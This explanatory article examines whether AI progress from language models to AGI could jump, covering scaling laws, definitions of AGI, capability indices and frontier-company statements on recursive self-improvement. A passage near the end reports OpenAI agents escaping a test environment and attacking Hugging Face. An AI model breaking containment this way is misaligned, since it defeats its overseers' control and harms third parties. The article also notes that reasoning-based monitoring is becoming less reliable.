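# The claimed jump from large language models to AGI, and the mechanisms that could produce one

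## What would count as a jump from language models to AGI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, which their developers have trained further to follow instructions, work through problems and use software tools. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several companies that build LLMs also aim to build AGI, and their leaders speak of a "takeoff" or an "intelligence explosion". Many readers take these terms to mean that AI will leap from today's chatbots to something far more capable, perhaps overnight.

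Researchers have disagreed for well over a decade about whether progress toward AGI will include a jump. Some expect continuous progress, in which a slightly worse version precedes every advance. Others expect a sudden jump somewhere near human level. They disagree partly about facts, but a good part of the dispute arises because they use the words "jump" and "AGI" to mean different things.

### How developers make a language model

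Training begins with an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually follows would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Prediction is the only goal at this stage, though predicting well requires a fair amount of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning.

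Training lowers a language model's loss. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives 0. The model's loss is the average over a large sample of text.

As developers enlarge the network, the data and the computing power ("compute") together, the loss falls along a regular curve. A formula for that curve is a scaling law. In its simplest form:

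L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the compute spent on training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes (because text is never wholly predictable), and A and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. With invented values of E = 1.7, α = 0.05, and a removable part that starts at 1.0, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part by 0.89, so the loss runs 2.70, 2.59, 2.49, 2.41. Each improvement takes ten times as much compute as the one before and is slightly smaller. Because this series has no jump, a jump in ability would have to come from the relation between loss and what a model can do, a better method that changes the constants, or compute that suddenly grows faster.

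Reinforcement learning comes after training on prediction. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, another model, or an automatic check) scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes one use of this method. OpenAI had just released its o3 model, which had learned through reinforcement learning to search the web and run tools while reasoning. When the model writes a certain keyword, the surrounding software performs the search and gives it the results, and the model continues reasoning. GPT-4 could use tools two years earlier, but it relied on instructions in its prompt rather than thorough training.

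A language model's weights stay fixed after training. If it works out how to use an unfamiliar software library for one user, it has to work it out again for the next, unless the developer retrains it or the surrounding software saves notes.

That surrounding software, including its tools, memory and prompts, is called the harness. A better harness can raise a system's score without any change to the model, so a jump in scores may not mean the model has improved. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), still recommends testing the whole system, because developers often keep its inner workings private and the parts may be hard to separate. The paper accepts the awkward result that the intelligence ascribed to a model then depends on its harness. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of chess. LLMs by themselves are mediocre players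 at best, but a system that can download and run a chess engine plays at a superhuman level. Adding the download tool would produce a large, sudden jump in the system's chess results.

### Definitions of AGI, and the dates that follow from them

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is useful because it refers to something measurable. Its weakness is that a system produces economic value only once people put it to work, and law or custom may keep it out of jobs it is able to do.

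*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses a series of levels rather than a single threshold for AGI. It ranks systems by depth (how well they perform against people who have the relevant skill) and breadth (how wide a range of tasks they cover). A general system qualifies for a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The paper also places other people's definitions of AGI on this scale.

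| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Definitions that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who held that the LLMs of 2023 were already AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg; Shanahan; Suleyman |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
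| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Artificial superintelligence |

The ladder makes it harder to talk vaguely about AGI, but it does not settle when AGI arrives. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions by how well an outsider could apply them, notes that a scheme of levels has no single threshold. There is also no fixed procedure for changing the levels later or choosing the tests, and both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme.

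The Forecasting Research Institute uses a far stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Because the 2050 median is conditional on that agreement, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%).

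AGI arrived in 2023 according to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in 2025 according to the economist Tyler Cowen, who said he knew it when he saw o3, and will arrive around mid-century by the Institute's definition. These people may well disagree about the technology too, but their definitions alone could produce most of the spread. Suppose a system starts at the 40th percentile on the typical cognitive task and climbs ten percentile points a year. It becomes Competent (50th percentile) after one year, Expert (90th) after five and Exceptional (99th) just before the end of the sixth. Three companies that each defined AGI by a different one of these levels could correctly announce it in three different years, even though the system improved at a constant rate.

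A definition of AGI can also make gradual progress look sudden. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing systems on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. One profile they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten. If that profile defined AGI, a system could be above the median on nine faculties for years, then qualify as soon as gradual improvement took it past the median on the tenth.

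### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that no capability threshold, wherever one draws it, marks a break in what AI does to the world. If a company declared that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have nothing to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose goal was an atomic explosion, which was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They argue that reaching AGI would be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects.

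Their main argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. They expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity, computing and the internet did. Those technologies spread slowly because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and societies had to settle new rules. On the dangers of AI, they distinguish capability, the capacity to solve a given task, from power, the means to change the outside world. People decide how much power a system gets, and can withhold it at any level of capability.

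Even if most of this is right, capability may still jump, since a technology can improve abruptly and spread slowly. Fully automating a task is also a threshold that matters, contrary to the claim that none does. Suppose a piece of work has ten stages of an hour each, and software takes over nine of them in negligible time. The worker now finishes a piece every hour instead of every ten, but still limits the pace. Once software can do the tenth stage too, that human limit is gone, and output depends on how many copies of the software one can run. Automating the ninth stage only doubled output, though it was also a single stage.

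The number of copies might be very large. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of a forecasting model by Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy, training an AI takes much more compute than running it, so anyone with enough machines to train a system capable of research can also run an enormous number of copies.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building their own successors) would lead to an intelligence explosion, because the cost of compute, the need for data from real-world interaction, and researchers' tendency to crowd into fashionable ideas would still limit research. But they grant that they could be wrong, that it might bring discontinuities, and that the world needs early warning of it, which narrows the dispute considerably. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture recursive self-improvement, since either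 could occur without the other. Diffusion is slow because many organisations must change how they work, but an AI company that automates its own research has to change only itself. The degree of automation in AI research is therefore a better thing to watch than declarations of AGI.

### Step, change of slope, runaway

"Jump" can mean at least three departures from a trend. A *step* is a sudden rise in capability, well above what the earlier trend predicted. A *change of slope* is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, with no step in the level. A *runaway* is progress that keeps accelerating because each gain makes the next one come sooner. Here are invented yearly scores for each, beside a trend of 15 points a year.

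| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 |
| Step | 100 | 115 | 150 | 165 | 180 |
| Change of slope | 100 | 115 | 140 | 165 | 190 |
| Runaway | 100 | 115 | 137 | 170 | 220 |

The three kinds of jump produce similar scores in year 3 (165, 165 and 170), so a single high score is very weak evidence of which kind has occurred. Scores over several years distinguish them. Progress returns to 15 points a year after the step and holds at 25 after the change of slope. In the runaway, the yearly gains are 15, 22, 33 and 50, with no new steady rate.

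Suppose that in a runaway the first gain of 15 points takes 12 months and each later gain of the same size takes two thirds as long as the one before: 12 months, 8, 5.3, 3.6 and so on. The total never exceeds 36 months, however many gains are added, so in theory capability becomes infinite at the end of the third year. Any real process would first reach some limit of chips, electricity, data or ideas, so the practical dispute over a runaway is about how soon that would happen.

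A growth rate is meaningful only on a stated scale. AI researchers often measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. It would reach 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. The horizon gains far more hours each year, but it still doubles three times a year, so no jump has taken place by the definitions above. A runaway would require earlier gains to shorten the doubling time.

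The same series shows how fast smooth progress can be. In three years, the imaginary system goes from doing an hour's work to doing about three months' work, and it would seem like a different machine each time to anyone who tried it once a year. Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In Davidson's model, published in January 2023, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. "Able" here means able in principle, before companies adapt the systems to each job. The three-year figure depends on very uncertain inputs. Davidson estimates that AI able to do all jobs needs between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The model does show that a very fast transition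 doesn't require a break in the curve.

Surprise is also a poor test of a jump. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, the evaluation group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the rise the experts expected by December had appeared before the survey closed. But the record had only about doubled, which is four months of progress on a trend that doubles every four months. The rise counts as a jump only if the previous record was set much less than four months earlier.

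### Measuring a departure from trend

To tell a step from ordinary progress one needs a scale that lasts, and benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, do not. Most of them saturate within one to three years, when the best models all score near the top. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gets round this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that, Epoch AI explains, draws on 41 benchmarks. Many models have taken several of the same tests, so a statistical fit can place an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one on the same line. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the formula:

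performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

C_m is the capability of model m, which becomes its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Extra capability raises the score a great deal near that point but hardly at all well above or below it.

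Real scores show how a single benchmark can suggest a leap and then a stall while a broader index rises more evenly. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o, from May 2024, has an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of 128.4 and solved 6% of the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, has an ECI score of 140.8 and solved 73%. In its "high" setting, GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 149.6 and 91%. The index rose 12 points over the first seven months and 9 over the next eight, while the benchmark score rose 67 percentage points and then 18.

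The research group AI Impacts, in its work on discontinuities in earlier technologies, sizes a step by the time that the old trend would have needed to cover the same ground:

size in years = (measured score − score the trend predicted) ÷ earlier rate per year

If the trend is 15 ECI points a year, a model that scores 5 points above the trend line has a step of 5/15 of a year, meaning it arrived four months early. For exponential trends, such as time horizons, the same calculation uses doublings instead of points.

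Whether a score counts as a jump depends heavily on the trend one assumes. In Epoch AI's table, scores rise by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 (125.7, March 2023) to GPT-5 in its "medium" setting (150.0, August 2025). Measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0, June 2024) to GPT-5, the rate is nearly 18 points a year. A score 5 points above trend therefore represents six months of progress at the slower rate and under three and a half months at the faster. Test settings matter about as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 4.4 points higher with extended reasoning (142.5) than without it (138.1). A single result 5 points above trend is therefore weak evidence of a jump, but a surplus of 20 or 30 points would be hard to attribute to the choice of trend or test settings.

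This measure makes advances in fast-moving fields look smaller. A gain of five points counts as five years if the trend was one point a year, but on a steep enough trend, a change that upends whole professions could count as only months. The number of years shows how unusual an advance was, but judging how much it matters requires looking at the capability itself.

Any proposed mechanism for a jump then has three questions to answer.

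1. Which input changes? It might be compute, data, the training method, the harness, or the amount of research that AI systems do.
2. If that input grows gradually, what turns it into a sudden output?
3. Is the result a step, a change of slope or a runaway, and on which scale?

An account with no answer to the second question is a forecast of fast progress, even if its wording is dramatic. For the competition mathematics scores of 2024, the answer is the S-shaped relation between capability and score. The input, general capability, rose quickly but without a leap to match the scores, and the S-shaped relation turned that rise into a step on one benchmark. The rise on the index was much gentler.

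## What the frontier companies say will happen

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all said that AI is starting to help build its own successors, and one of them says this has sped up progress sharply. Most of their published statements describe steady exponential progress, a change in the rate of progress, or runaway progress that might follow if AI takes over AI research. Far fewer describe an overnight leap from chatbot to AGI.

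### A smooth curve with dramatic names

*The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, and a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The essay later describes progress as continuous rather than a sudden jump, comparing it to an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve".

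Altman is right about how an exponential looks. Suppose capability doubles every year and stands at 8 today. It rose by 2 the year before last and by 4 last year, and it will rise by 8 next year and 16 the year after. The curve would look the same, in proportion, from 80 or 800, so no point on it is special and an exponential has no event horizon. Altman uses both images without reconciling them. Fortune (2025) took the title as the better guide and placed him in the slow, or at least slowish, takeoff camp.

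Altman forecasts that the current trend will continue, but he also describes how progress could run away if AI speeds up AI research. Researchers who could do a decade's work in a year would be working 10 times as fast, and those who could do it in a month, 120 times as fast. He calls the present use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also mentions other self-reinforcing loops: the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build more robots. He thinks the insights behind GPT-4 and o3 will take developers very far, so he is not counting on a new method.

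Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also describes progress as exponential. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that over four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is enormous progress, but nothing in his description implies a sudden jump.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how smooth progress can feel sudden. By OpenAI's account, passing the popular idea of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, seemed impossibly distant and then suddenly close. Then AI passed it, and little in the world changed. OpenAI expected AI to soon do tasks that take a person days or weeks, while day-to-day life would feel "surprisingly constant". For policy, it considered two cases. AI at about today's level could spread like earlier technologies, under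 ordinary rules, but superintelligence might develop and spread faster than any technology before it, and would need closer cooperation with governments.

In its April 2025 technical paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that capability will not leap far ahead of inputs such as compute and research effort. Safety researchers need an assumption like this if they hope to learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. But it only limits how much capability can grow for a given increase in inputs. If AI systems begin to supply the research effort, that input could multiply within a year, and capability could rise with it very quickly without violating the assumption.

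The word "jumps" does appear in *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who expects the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". Just before this, he describes the three years since mid-2023, when an OpenAI project first convinced him that the company could scale up the training of models that reason in steps. He also writes that this speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. By a "jump" he probably means the whole advance from the models of 2023 to the agents of 2026. Another advance of that kind would not require a break in the trend. Epoch AI's index rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a further 24 points over the next 29 months would continue at the same rate.

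Pachocki also describes progress as gradual. He credits growing compute and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries researchers make as they scale. He allows for some surprise, because large training runs are experiments and OpenAI's researchers do not always foresee the results.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, is the fullest company account of where progress might lead. It describes three possible futures.

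In one scenario, progress stalls as the exponential trends flatten into S-curves. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. Chips or electricity could also run short. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has begun to level off.

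In another future, AI does most of the work of AI development while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence favors this future. The rate of progress would increase, perhaps several times as AI takes over more of the work.

The most extreme future is full recursive self-improvement. The pace of improvement would depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. A runaway could happen in this future, and Favaro and Clark admit they have no good intuitions about what such a world would look like.

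None of these futures contains a step. The one Anthropic considers likeliest also has a built-in limit, which Favaro and Clark acknowledge by citing Amdahl's law. The law gives the overall speed-up of a process when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original work that people still do, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, however large s is. Anthropic imagines a future in which people do only a single-digit percentage of the work, to set direction. A human share of 9% allows at most an 11-fold gain, and a share of 1% allows at most 100-fold. But in the same future, Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The larger figure is a thousandfold gain, which would require the human share to fall to 0.1%. Such a company would be hard to distinguish from one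 run entirely by AI.

The ceiling also weakens Anthropic's claim that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement. If people keep a fixed share of the work, the speed-up approaches a limit. The gains would keep compounding only if the human share kept shrinking or people got faster at their part. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code.

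Favaro and Clark expect acceleration without brilliant new ideas. They write that AI is "rarely advanced by 'eureka!' moments". Their exceptions include the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network works on each token. Such ideas arrive years apart. In between, developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that sort of work.

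This is a plausible description of how AI researchers spend their time, and it is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that one discovery will turn a chatbot into AGI. It does not establish how much of the total gain came from the exceptions. If rare ideas produced half of all progress, automating the routine work would speed up only the other half, at least until AI could supply such ideas too. Anthropic's own account of a stall depends on that possibility.

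Favaro and Clark say that even full recursive self-improvement would not transform daily life at once. However intelligent AI becomes, learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, and an election could not be held before the constitution allows it. Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree that the laboratories may move very fast while most people notice much less change.

### Claims that progress has already sped up

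In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the stronger claim that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. People can test this claim because it gives a date and a cause for the acceleration. He also warned that the process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, which would be a runaway.

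In June, Anthropic had reported an earlier change of slope, with the length of task that models could complete doubling about every four months instead of every seven. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. Task length therefore doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Both figures exceed the old trend, which would have given fewer than two doublings a year, but these three models do not show a rate that keeps rising.

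Anthropic's suggestion that AI could handle tasks of several weeks in 2027 also requires only that the existing trend continue at its current rate. A task length of 12 hours that doubles every four months reaches 96 hours in a year, which is more than two working weeks.

Public test scores could hardly have confirmed Amodei's claim by September. At its trend of 15 points a year, Epoch AI's index rises just under 4 points in three months. If the pace had doubled in June, the best model in September would have scored only about 4 points above the old trend, and a change in test settings could produce the same gap.

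About a week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave a more cautious assessment. It announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said that AI agents were meaningfully speeding up its research, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. This is because compute limits progress, and the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time as other tasks are automated.

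Google DeepMind reported even less acceleration in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship model. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), DeepMind surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon is above the trend line, which DeepMind attributes to more investment and compute, not to AI speeding up research.

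Argon's score is the closest thing to a jump in any of these statements, and it has an ordinary explanation, which is that the company got a better result by using more resources. DeepMind's evidence against acceleration is fairly weak. Its survey covered only twelve people, and a few months of scores may be too few to detect even a real 30% increase. Amodei was also writing about the whole industry, and Anthropic could have sped up while Google did not.

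### Recursive self-improvement, begun or still to come

Around the time of the Argon report, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told a round table that Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini, and that the company was starting to enter recursive self-improvement. According to *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026), on the Indonesian news site JawaPos, he expected Google's team to be several generations further on by the time the public watched the video. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on self-improvement, wrote that the process speeds up once the team that refines a model after its initial training asks for an allowance of Argon instead of raw chips.

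Brin and DeepMind's safety report seem to contradict each other, but they may just be defining "recursive self-improvement" differently. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay explain that some companies use the term for any AI contribution to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. In the loose sense, it began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

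Altman could therefore describe a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement in 2025 and Brin a beginning in 2026, while Anthropic, using the strict sense, could write in June 2026, "We are not there yet". Anthropic's timeline of its own work gives the date "20XX?" for the stage at which AI builds and trains models by itself. On the day OpenAI published both its research update and Pachocki's essay, the software developer Simon Willison joked on his blog that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI" (Willison, 2026). The comparison is fair because the date of arrival depends on the definition in both cases.

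In March 2026, Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop". Less human involvement does not by itself show that the models are improving any faster. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that development speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Whether this leads to runaway acceleration depends on how much harder research gets as it advances.

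The iXBT article also reports that some specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the research firm Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months unless government intervention slowed development. That would put it between January and October 2027, five to fourteen months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Full self-improvement seems to require such a researcher, so these specialists either expected faster progress than OpenAI officially plans for or were using a looser definition.

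Company leaders do not treat a runaway as inevitable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Pachocki thinks that progress will increasingly be limited by how confident developers are that they can still see what their systems are doing. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and this method is becoming less reliable. Both men are forecasting what happens if AI development continues on its present path, and they ask for checks on it.

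### Where the idea of a sudden jump comes from

In July 2026, days after news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Musk posted much the same thing. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term in a 2005 book that predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's version, which begins while daily life still seems normal. Any new capability can then count as evidence that the singularity has arrived, so it is hard to say what observation would count against Altman's remark or what shape of progress it predicts.

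The attack is also weak evidence of a break. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. These agents were pursuing a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, refers to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, by Quartz's count. The image has a similar effect because it describes an end state, with a whole population already in place, and leaves readers to imagine how it got there. It does contain one real source of sudden change. If a new model is just good enough to do some job, thousands of copies become good enough on the same day, so the supply of labour for that job jumps even if the model is only slightly better than the one before.

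With small changes in wording, press reports sometimes make a company's warning about an uncertain future sound like news of an imminent event. Scientific American wrote that Anthropic had claimed AI systems might be "on the cusp" of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had written that it had not reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable, but that this could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

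The claims of speed come from the company leaders themselves. Altman imagined solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next, and Amodei wrote "drastically faster". The main thing readers add is a single moment when the system changes from a chatbot into AGI.

Release decisions could produce such a moment for the public even if development is smooth. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities out of deployment. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 15 points over a year, and the company releases nothing until the year is over. Its customers would see the whole 15-point gain in one day. If companies follow calls to hold models back for safety, progress could therefore look more abrupt from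 outside.

### Whether the companies are selling something

All of these forecasts come from companies that need investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but objects to letting the people who run it decide how to control it. In June, Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, urged an industry-wide pause while it prepared to go public, and Fortune (2026) remarked on the timing. xAI has raised $20 billion, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

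Some people suspect that talk of an intelligence explosion helps the companies raise money, because investors will pay more for a company that seems about to automate its own research. They also suspect that it shapes regulation in the companies' favour, because strict rules are easier for rich companies to meet and a general slowdown would keep the leading company ahead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of both hype and regulatory capture.

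The usual reply is that these companies have asked for a slower pace and taken other steps, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted to excite investors. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whether or not competitors followed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

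This answers the suspicion about fundraising reasonably well, but the suspicion about regulation less well. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nobody has yet built the systems to verify that, so Anthropic has not had to give anything up. By November Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and arguing that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry more effectively from the lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, had already read Amodei's January essay as a commitment to racing. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds a circular argument in Pachocki's essay as well, in which the best reason to keep building more powerful AI quickly is the need to defend against powerful AI.

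OpenAI's figures also show that a restriction may do little to slow a company down. On August 7, it tightened security around its Astra model after early signs of critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the loss.

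A company's motive to exaggerate is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false. Statements against a company's interest, such as OpenAI's warning that research will speed up less than its activity figures, deserve somewhat more trust. DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration undercuts Brin, but it is less clearly against the company's interest, because a safety report that found high risk could oblige DeepMind to add costly safeguards.

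The table lists the main statements in order of date.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Kind of jump | Mechanism named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Capability will not leap far ahead of its inputs | No step relative to inputs | Compute and research effort |
| Altman | June 2025 | The takeoff has started, on "one smooth curve" | None so far; a runaway if research speeds up enough | AI that helps AI research; investment; robots |
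| OpenAI | November 2025 | AI will soon do tasks of days or weeks; daily life will change slowly | None | None |
| Amodei | January 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | The image does not specify one | Large numbers of AI systems |
| Musk | March 2026 | People are less and less involved in building Grok | Unspecified | AI that builds AI |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Progress stalls, gains compound, or AI builds its successors | None, change of slope (likeliest) or runaway | Automation of AI development |
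| Altman | July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Unspecified | None |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Agents speed up research, but overall progress lags behind activity | Change of slope | AI agents |
| Pachocki | September 2026 | More "capability jumps", at least as large as before | Continuing trend, possibly a runaway | Compute, then automated research |
| Amodei | September 2026 | AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer | Change of slope; a runaway if unchecked | AI that builds AI |
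| Brin | October 2026 | Google is entering recursive self-improvement | Unspecified | Gemini helps build the next Gemini |
| Google DeepMind | October 2026 | No significant acceleration of research; Argon is above trend | A possible small step | Investment and compute |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Laws should prevent full recursive self-improvement | A runaway, if nothing prevents it | AI that builds AI |

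## Abilities that appear only above a certain scale

Larger language models can sometimes do things that smaller models of the same design could not do at all. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If they are right, a jump might not need a new method. A developer could keep enlarging the same kind of network, see the loss fall smoothly as usual, and find that the latest model has a new ability.

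### The cases from 2022

Many of the cases come from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples and a new question, and the model answers without further training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (network weights). Google's LaMDA showed a similar jump at 68 billion. Scores for unscrambling words, transliterating phonetic script and answering questions in Persian rose above chance at about the same scale.

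The table gives some of the scales at which Wei and colleagues first found an ability. They measure training compute in arithmetic operations.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gains from reasoning step by step on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
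| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

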